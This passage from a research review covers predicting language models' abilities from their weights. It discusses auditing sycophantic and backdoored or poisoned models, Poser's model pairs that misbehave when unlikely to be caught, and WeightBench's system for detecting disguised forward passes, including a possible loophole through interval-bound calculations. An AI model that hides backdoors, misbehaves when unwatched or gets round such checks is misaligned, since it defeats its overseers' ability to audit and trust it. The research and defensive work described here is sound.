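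The arithmetic behind these answers was often good. For example, Opus 5.5 worked out that one network had received only about three updates. The network kept running averages that start at 1 and retain nine tenths of their old value at each update, so with little else added, they would be about $0.9^3 = 0.729$ after three updates. The stored values were close to that. Opus 5.5 also inferred that networks trained on Japanese characters had seen grey images, although the prompt said the images were in colour. However, it mistook the characters for handwritten digits.

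Opus 5.5 reported that it had examined the first and last layers closely and only sampled those between. In one case, it reported following 7 of 77 channels. Ahmed concludes that the readings combine local arithmetic with guesses based on well-known datasets, and finds no evidence that Opus 5.5 traces how signals pass through the whole network.

Ahmed's audit is a useful warning about impressive dataset names, but it doesn't refute Takehi and colleagues. Ahmed used a different model and different networks, ran most configurations only once, and says explicitly that the audit does not show the original results to be wrong. The most telling test, renumbering, had a single run. Nobody asked the model to calculate an output for a given image, which would have tested tracing directly. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be beyond any reader, however well it understands networks.

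Giving the model a calculator would help to distinguish poor understanding from poor arithmetic. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) does this with networks that make clinical predictions. It compares language models given the weights but no tools, the weights and a calculator, or a calculator and only the network's predictions. If the last two groups did equally well, the weights would have added nothing.

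### Finding a sycophant or a backdoor

For safety, detecting a hidden tendency from a model's weights matters more than detecting a game. Takehi and colleagues came close to testing this with pairs of fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google language model. One copy in each pair was trained to be sycophantic (to agree with users even when they are wrong). Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It identified the sycophantic copy in all three pairs when it could write its own prompts and look at the attention patterns they produced.

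This fits the idea that activations make an audit easier, because the auditor can compare the models' behaviour on an input chosen for the audit. But the auditor has to know what to look for. Astra knew that one copy was sycophantic, so it could write prompts that would bring out the sycophancy.

Kundu got a different result. Using only the weights, Python and the model's vocabulary, Opus 5.5 picked the sycophantic copy in all six attempts. Guessing would do this one time in 64 if the attempts were independent, but there were only three pairs, with two attempts at each. If both attempts at a pair always gave the same answer, guessing would get all six right one time in eight. Kundu also trained new copies for the experiment, so the result may differ from the original because of the copies rather than the readers.

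In a harder test, Goworek and colleagues trained language models with 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They gave Astra the weights of a clean and a poisoned model as text files and told it that one of the two was poisoned. Astra could read and write files but not run code. The researchers also tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a model. These adapters gave a 0.8-billion-parameter model a harmless or malicious personality, or a hidden backdoor.

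| What Astra had to pick out of a pair | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by extra training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of reasoning effort |

Guessing would get at least 7 out of 10 right about one time in six, so only two of these results are clearly better than chance. Both still need some caution because they involve so few models or adapters. All ten runs on the model poisoned throughout training compared the same two models, so they show that Astra detected the same difference each time, but not that it would detect one in other models. The 32 comparisons of malicious adapters used only four adapters, two harmless and two malicious.

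Astra also picked the right model for the wrong reason. It found that some rarely used tokens had changed from their starting values in the poisoned model, and wrongly identified them as the trigger. They had changed because the model had learned to write gibberish drawn from the whole vocabulary. Astra did not find the keyword or describe the malicious behaviour in any of the runs.

Astra also knew in advance that something was wrong with one of two models, so it didn't have to solve the easier half of the problem, which is detecting that a fault exists. A developer with a single new model doesn't know this and has no clean copy for comparison. To judge a method for that case, testers would also need to run it on many ordinary models and count its false alarms.

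### An edit that raised a mathematics score

The most widely reported result came from changing a model's weights. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 7.9 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Astra raised the score to 48.1 per cent by editing 131,072 weights, 0.016 per cent of the total.

According to Kundu, Astra had Python and a budget for running Qwen on practice problems, and found that the model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction in the model's activations, written mainly by layers 15 and 19, and removed that direction from 64 columns of weights in each layer. The share of answers that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent. Scores rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent on GSM8K and from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

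Astra therefore did not teach Qwen mathematics. *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, makes this point and notes that the method brought no significant gain on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops. Gemma's mistakes were ordinary errors in arithmetic and algebra, with no single fault to repair. In Qwen, the edit elicited a latent ability that the usual test had understated by about 40 points.

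It isn't static weight analysis, though, because Astra ran Qwen and read its answers before making the edit. The gain also doesn't prove that Astra's explanation was right. Kundu repeated the experiment with Opus 5.5, which left the internal layers alone. Instead, it made the model's choice of words more random and adjusted how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. The score rose from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent. Adding randomness alone, which any user can do by changing a setting, raised it to about 21 or 22 per cent. A critic whom Goworek and colleagues cite found that the original gain, too, shrinks sharply under other settings.

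When a model scores badly, testers should check whether it is getting stuck, which they can learn from its answers without examining its weights.

### Models trained to read other models

General-purpose models such as Astra have to find their own method for reading a network. Researchers can also train a language model specifically to do this, using networks whose behaviour they already know. *Weight Oracles*, by Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, applies this approach to raw weights. According to Ahmed, the training gets harder in stages, and the trained model uses ordinary code for calculations that don't involve weights. It reached up to 99 per cent accuracy on held-out cases when simulating small transformers.

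That is far more dependable than Opus 5.5's work by hand, and it suggests that a language model can follow a computation through a small network when it has training and help with the arithmetic. But simulating a network shows only what it does with a particular input, so the auditor still has to choose which inputs to try. To find an unknown ability, the auditor would need a reader that can describe the network's behaviour in general.

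Diff Interpretation Tuning has a more limited aim, which may make it more practical. It trains an adapter that describes how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. A developer with the model from before and after fine-tuning could use the description to look for abilities that fine-tuning added. The method would help less with abilities from pre-training, where the only earlier version of the model has random weights.

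Activation Oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A tester can ask an oracle any question in ordinary language, such as what the model knows about a person it hasn't named, whereas a success probe answers only one fixed question. This could reveal knowledge that the model has but leaves out of its answer. The tester still has to supply an input that produces the relevant activations and decide whether to believe the oracle. If the oracle fills gaps with familiar answers, as Opus 5.5 did, it could describe an ability that the other model doesn't have.

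## How are methods that predict abilities from internals tested?

Researchers can test a method that predicts abilities from internals by trying it on models whose abilities they already know. A full test would need a large set of language models that have different abilities and that the method's developers had not seen. The method would predict each model's abilities from its weights alone, and the researchers would count how often it was right. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues called for such methods and for proof that they are sensitive enough, but nobody seems to have published a full test on large language models. The closest are WeightBench, a set of tasks from November 2026, and a 2020 competition on image networks.

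### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the test set contains 40 models and the researchers have checked each one for 10 abilities. Of the 400 pairs of a model and an ability, the model has the ability in 280. Someone who answered "present" every time, without examining any of the models, would be right 70 per cent of the time.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving present and absent abilities equal weight:

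$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P}{280} + \frac{A}{120}\right)$$

where $P$ is the number of present abilities that the method calls present, and $A$ is the number of absent ones that it calls absent. Always answering "present" gives $P = 280$ and $A = 0$, for a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent.

Simple rules can still do well on this measure. Suppose that half of the 40 models are large and half are small, and that five of the abilities are easy and five are hard. All 20 large models and 18 of the small ones have each easy ability, while 16 large models and 2 small ones have each hard ability. This again makes 280 positive pairs. None of the rules below looks at a single weight:

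| Rule | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy over all pairs | Balanced accuracy for each ability, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "present" | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| "Present" for easy abilities only | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| "Present" for large models only | 70% | 74% | 81% |
| "Present" for easy abilities, and for hard ones if the model is large | 90% | 86% | 68% |

The second rule scores 80 per cent based only on which abilities are common. Calculating balanced accuracy separately for each ability removes that advantage, but the rule based on size then scores 81 per cent. The last rule is right about nine pairs in ten, and does worse in the final column only because it fails to identify the two small models that lack each easy ability.

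Parameter count has to be one of the baselines, because a method that reads a model's weights can also count them. A predictor trained on many models could learn to detect only size, and its developers might not notice.

Size alone is also too weak a baseline, because small recent models can do things that much larger old ones couldn't. A better baseline would also include training compute or a score on a standard benchmark. Ruan and colleagues' general-ability score, for instance, captured most of the differences between models on common benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that it is hard to tell in advance which safety benchmarks are uncorrelated with general capability, and recommended that developers of new ones report the correlation. Developers of ability predictors could likewise report how closely their predictions correlate with general capability.

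Researchers could also compare only models of similar size. In the example, each hard ability is missing from four of the 20 large models. The rule based on size gives all 20 the same answer, so a method that could pick out those four would be getting information from the weights that the parameter count doesn't provide.

Balanced accuracy can make a method look more useful than it would be in practice, where the most worrying abilities may be rare. Suppose a method correctly identifies 90 per cent of present abilities and 90 per cent of absent ones. If the ability is present in only 10 of 1,000 cases, the method will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that when detectors of unusual inputs raise too many false alarms, operators stop paying attention.

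Probabilities would give a developer more information than yes-or-no answers. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticises 79 per cent of the benchmarks it reviewed for reducing safety to pass rates and treating these as well-calibrated probabilities. A benchmark for predictors could score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the ability is present and 0 if it isn't. Always answering "70 per cent" in the example gives an average score of 0.21, so a useful method would have to score below that.

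### Holding out whole families

Models in the same family share an architecture, training text and much else, so a method can appear to detect abilities when it is only detecting which family a model belongs to. Suppose the 40 models belong to eight families of five, and the researchers pick 10 at random for the test and give the other 30 to the method's developers. The chance that a given test model has no relative among those 30 is about 1 in 650. A predictor could then do very well by identifying the model's family and predicting that it has the same abilities as its relatives.

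The 2019 study that Unterthiner and colleagues criticised had the same problem, because its training set contained near-copies of the test networks. Ye and colleagues' predictor of BIG-Bench scores did not use weights, but it also predicted a model's score on a task less accurately when it had no results on that task from other models in the same family.

Researchers therefore need to keep entire model families out of the method's development. They should define a family by descent rather than brand, because companies often build models by fine-tuning another company's. A test model and a development model that both descend from the same version of Llama belong to the same family, even if their names differ.

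This provides much less evidence than 400 independent pairs would. If a method tends to be right or wrong about a whole family at once, the test in effect has only eight results, and guessing would get at least six of them right about one time in seven. Adding more fine-tuned copies of the same models would add pairs but little evidence, so a convincing benchmark would need many separately trained families.

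A developer's next model will also differ from all earlier ones in ways that a random choice of held-out families doesn't reproduce. The attempt to estimate ability from easy transcripts, for example, failed when the first reasoning models arrived. Researchers could test whether a method still works after such changes by holding out the newest families and letting the method's designers see only older models.

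### What safety benchmarks have covered

Most safety benchmarks test models rather than methods for predicting what models can do. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent test only for predefined risks.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, has tried to widen the range of benchmarks by offering prizes. Its first competition invited ideas for them in four categories, including monitoring, which the center described as discovering unintended model functionality. The competition was due to accept entries until August 2023, but a commenter on the announcement wrote that it had been cancelled.

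The second competition, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 and offered $250,000. The Center for AI Safety required benchmarks to separate safety clearly from capabilities, so that work on them wouldn't simply encourage more capable models. A test of ability predictors can meet that condition, because improving a predictor does not make the model it examines more capable.

The SafeBench competition received nearly 100 entries and gave prizes to eight, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025). Several winners measure what models can do by running them, including Cybench, which uses hacking exercises, and a test of whether models can correct mistakes in biological laboratory protocols. None of the eight tests whether a method can predict an unseen model's abilities from its weights.

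Afterwards, the organisers at the Center for AI Safety wrote that they would like to see "more benchmarks covering emerging capabilities", along with more on agents and real-world testing, though they considered all four of their categories well represented. Their request covers more than forecasting, since they used the same phrase for situational awareness, which one of the winning benchmarks measures by asking the model questions.

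Poser comes closest to the full test. It contains 324 pairs of fine-tuned language models. In role-play scenarios, one model in each pair always behaves well, while the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to be caught. A detection method has to tell them apart using only their internals. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score above about 55 per cent would be unlikely to be luck if the pairs were independent. But Poser tests for a tendency to misbehave, which is little evidence of whether a model can, for example, write an exploit.

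### The 2020 competition on predicting generalisation

The NeurIPS machine-learning conference hosted a competition in 2020 called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Entrants wrote programs that took a trained image network and its training data and returned one number, which was meant to be higher for networks with a larger gap between their accuracy on the training images and on new ones. The organisers then ran the programs on networks the entrants hadn't seen.

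To keep simple baselines from scoring well, the organisers measured how much information a program's numbers gave about the gap beyond what the training settings gave, a quantity called conditional mutual information. Suppose deeper networks always had larger gaps. A program that returned a network's depth would put the networks in roughly the right order but score zero, because it would give the same number to all networks of equal depth.

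A benchmark for language models could copy this and give credit only for predictive accuracy beyond what model size and family provide. The rest of the competition applies less well to language models. The programs could run each network on its training images, so they weren't limited to analyzing its weights. They also predicted a single quantity, the gap between training and test accuracy, which doesn't show which abilities a network has.

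### WeightBench

*WeightBench*, by three researchers at the University of Southern Mississippi, tests how well language models can read and edit other networks. It has 42 tasks, on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. Ten involve only reading. In one, the language model gets the weights of a small network and has to identify the environment it was trained in. In another, it has to find the induction heads in a transformer after the researchers have removed the input and output embeddings (the tables that connect tokens to the network's internal numbers). In a third, it gets a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning and has to identify the concept that the fine-tuning taught.

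For all ten, the researchers ban forward passes (running the network on an input). Otherwise, a language model could find the answer by trial and error without studying the weights. The language model works in a sandbox that has no software for running models and can connect only to the language model's provider and the server that supplies the weights.

The language model can still write its own code, so it could run a forward pass itself, which is only a series of matrix multiplications. The researchers couldn't prevent this by limiting computation, because legitimate analysis of a large matrix often takes more computation than a forward pass. Instead, they modified NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, to track where each array came from. The system flags a run if the code multiplies activations by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result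 by another weight matrix, since a network performs these same steps.

The researchers checked the system by scripting 29 ways of cheating and 30 honest analyses and running each three times. The system flagged 28 of the cheats every time and never flagged an honest analysis. The sandbox blocked the remaining cheat. However, the test covered only cheats that the researchers had thought of, and a capable language model might find another.

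One exception looks risky. The rules allow an agent to calculate the range of values that a layer could produce. If each input lies between $l$ and $u$, the upper limit of the layer's output, before any bias, is

$$\max(W,0)\,u + \min(W,0)\,l$$

where $W$ is the weight matrix. When $l$ and $u$ are equal, this reduces to $Wu$, which is exactly what the layer computes for that one input. An agent could in principle run a whole network this way, one layer at a time, unless one of the other checks caught it.

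The researchers also tried to prevent the language models from relying on memory by generating the networks from random seeds and rearranging their internal units without changing what the networks compute. This way, a language model can't look up a remembered position. Ahmed's renumbering of an image classifier's outputs served a similar purpose.

### How well the language models read

The reading score in the table is close to plain accuracy because WeightBench's penalties for bad edits don't affect tasks without edits. The next column covers five tasks about telling a blocked ability from a missing one. The researchers quarantined a run if any of 28 warning flags went off, and the last column counts these runs across all the tasks each model attempted.

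| Model | Reading (10 tasks) | Blocked or missing (5 tasks) | Quarantined runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.928 | 0.260 | 7 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.744 | 0.492 | 11 of 77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.671 | 0.491 | 7 of 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 1 of 77 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 0.470 | 0.181 | 13 of 42 |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the networks very well, but its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may not be real. A quarantined run scores zero until a person reviews it, and nobody has reviewed any. If Opus had two runs on each reading task, five zeros in those 20 runs would have capped its score at 0.75. GPT-6.1 Sol can't have had any zeros on these tasks, because with one run per task, a single zero would have capped its score at 0.9. Ten of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38 runs also used different agent software from the rest.

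All the runs used one random seed and the default difficulty. The Claude models had two attempts at most tasks, and the other two models had one. With only ten reading tasks, a single task can change a model's score by up to 0.1, so the reversal between Haiku and Sonnet, for instance, is probably due to chance.

The tasks about blocked and missing abilities matter more for forecasters. In these tasks, someone asks the agent to give a network some skill with a small edit. The agent should make the edit if the network already has the skill but something is blocking it. For example, endless repetition blocked the mathematical ability of the small Qwen model that GPT-6 Astra repaired. The agent should refuse if the network never learned the necessary knowledge, because no small edit can supply it.

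The three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on each of these tasks, which the researchers describe as essentially random guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek scored lower, but this may be due to quarantined or unfinished runs and doesn't necessarily show worse judgement. Developers need this distinction to tell whether a model's low score hides a latent ability, but so far none of these models can draw it reliably from weights.

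It isn't certain that anyone could solve every WeightBench task. WeightBench has so far confirmed that 39 of its 42 tasks can be solved, but for half of the 42, its own solution used something the language models didn't have, such as gradients. Such a solution shows that a good edit exists, but not that someone could find it by studying the weights.

WeightBench is therefore a good test of a narrower skill than the one Hendrycks and colleagues wanted. In each reading task, a language model answers a particular question about a network, usually a small one. A model could answer all ten correctly and still be unable to list the abilities of an unfamiliar large model.

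### Knowing the right answers

Any benchmark of this kind needs a reliable record of which abilities the models have, but a failed test does not establish that an ability is absent. Suppose that 12 of the 120 abilities recorded as absent in the example are latent, and the researchers' tests failed to bring them out. A perfect method would call them present, and the benchmark would count 12 errors, giving the method a balanced accuracy of 95 per cent. A method that predicted only the test results would get 100 per cent. The perfect method would score lower because it found latent abilities, even though finding them is the main reason to look at weights.

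Researchers could reduce these errors by fine-tuning every model that fails a test before recording the ability as absent, since fine-tuning on a few demonstrations often recovers a hidden skill. But fine-tuning can also teach a skill the model lacked, and in the example researchers would have to do it for 120 pairs.

Researchers could also follow up on each disagreement between a method and behavioral tests. If the method indicates that a model has an ability the tests have not shown, a separate team could spend a fixed amount of effort trying to elicit it. Success would be unusually strong evidence for the method, because existing scores could not have revealed the ability.

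Hendrycks and colleagues proposed implanting hidden functions in models so that researchers know the right answer. Poser does this with tendencies, and research on password-locked models does it with abilities. Implants are useful for finding bad methods, since a method that misses an implanted ability probably can't be trusted to find natural ones. It's less clear whether a method that finds implanted abilities would also find natural ones.

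An implanted ability may be easier to find than one a model learned during pre-training. Researchers usually implant abilities by briefly fine-tuning a finished model, which may leave traces unrelated to the ability. Astra identified a poisoned language model partly from changes to rarely used tokens, but misinterpreted those changes. If researchers use the same procedure for every implant, a method can end up detecting that procedure instead of the ability. Nobody seems to have measured how much easier implants are to find, so a detection rate for implanted abilities can't be converted into one for natural abilities.

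Comparison models can remove part of this advantage. In Poser, both models in a pair were fine-tuned, so a method can't tell which one misbehaves from signs of fine-tuning alone. Researchers who implant a skill could similarly train other copies of the model for just as long on something harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggested a contest for detecting backdoors, in which researchers take turns hiding functions in models as attackers and looking for them as auditors. They thought this could help research on hidden functions in general. Attackers would have a reason to avoid obvious traces, which would make the functions harder to find but not necessarily more like natural abilities.

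The most realistic option is to train pairs of models from the start, one with the text that teaches an ability and one without it. The ability would then develop as it normally does, and the researchers would still know which model had it. Howe did something similar for copying in tiny networks. With large models, each member of a pair would need its own pre-training run. It would also be hard to find and remove all the text that teaches a broad skill such as programming.

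### Who can test frontier models

Researchers outside the leading companies can run most of these tests on models with public weights. For a company's own best models, they need permission and the right kind of access. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators are often limited to black-box access, which rules out every method that uses internals. They propose three levels of access:

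| Level | Access to the model | When they think it may be suitable | Internal methods it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk | None |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited internals, such as activations or output probabilities | Releases with significant jumps in capability | Probes and activation oracles, if the access includes activations |
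| AL3 | White-box: full access, including gradients and fine-tuning | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results | All of them, including static weight analysis |

They believe the levels correspond to three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which doesn't define the term. White-box access corresponds to the code's "more innovative" processes, so evaluators can't expect to get it as a matter of ordinary practice.

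Companies have reasons to refuse outside evaluators deeper access to their models. Stolen weights would give a competitor or a criminal the whole model, and even output probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, for instance with an interface that runs an evaluator's tools on the model without exposing its parameters.

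Such an interface would work well for a fixed program that analyzes static weights. The evaluators could test the program on open models, send it to the company and get back only its predictions. Ten yes-or-no answers contain ten bits of information, which is far too little to leak a useful part of the weights. Evaluators with less than a week could still do this, because the slow work of validating the program would already be done.

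This would be much harder with a language model as the reader. In WeightBench, the agent looks through the weights freely and sends what it finds to its own provider. A company wouldn't want to send parts of its best model to a competitor, so it would probably have to use one of its own models as the reader. Outsiders would then have to rely on that model's honesty as well as its skill.

Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer, keep each side's secrets hidden from the other but require all the parties to be online at the same time. They also expect that privacy-preserving tools will need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably for large computations.
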